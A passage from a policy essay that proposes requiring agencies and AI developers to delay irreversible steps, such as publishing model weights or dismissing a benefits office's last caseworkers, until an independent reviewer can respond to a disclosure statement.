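Section 7(d) suggests a better answer: delay only the irreversible step. A developer could sell access to its model from the first day and wait perhaps 60 days, about as long as a formal wildlife consultation usually takes, before publishing the weights. Moonshot waited at most eleven days with Kimi K3. The delay would still disadvantage researchers and small companies that need the weights. The other two cases are slower anyway, since an office takes years to lose its caseworkers and nobody has to sign a fifteen-year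 contract quickly.

Disclosure may change little, as Kaiser found with logging plans. An agency that has already decided to automate can thoroughly describe what its successors will lose and then go ahead. One reply is that writing the description can change the agency. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) gives the example of an agency full of dam engineers that must hire fisheries scientists to study the effects on fish. Those scientists are likely to care about fish and will bring that view into the agency. A benefits office that had to report on its manual skills might similarly have to keep somebody who understood them.

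Attitudes may plausibly change that way over many years, but that would be too slow for an office that plans to close its manual service in the spring. A stronger reply is to delay the irreversible step while an independent reviewer has a fixed time to answer the statement. To limit paperwork, the duty could apply only where reversing a decision would take more than a year, cost more than a set amount or be impossible. The benefits office could then install its software at once, but it could not dismiss its last caseworkers until the reviewer had watched the other staff handle a day's claims without the software.
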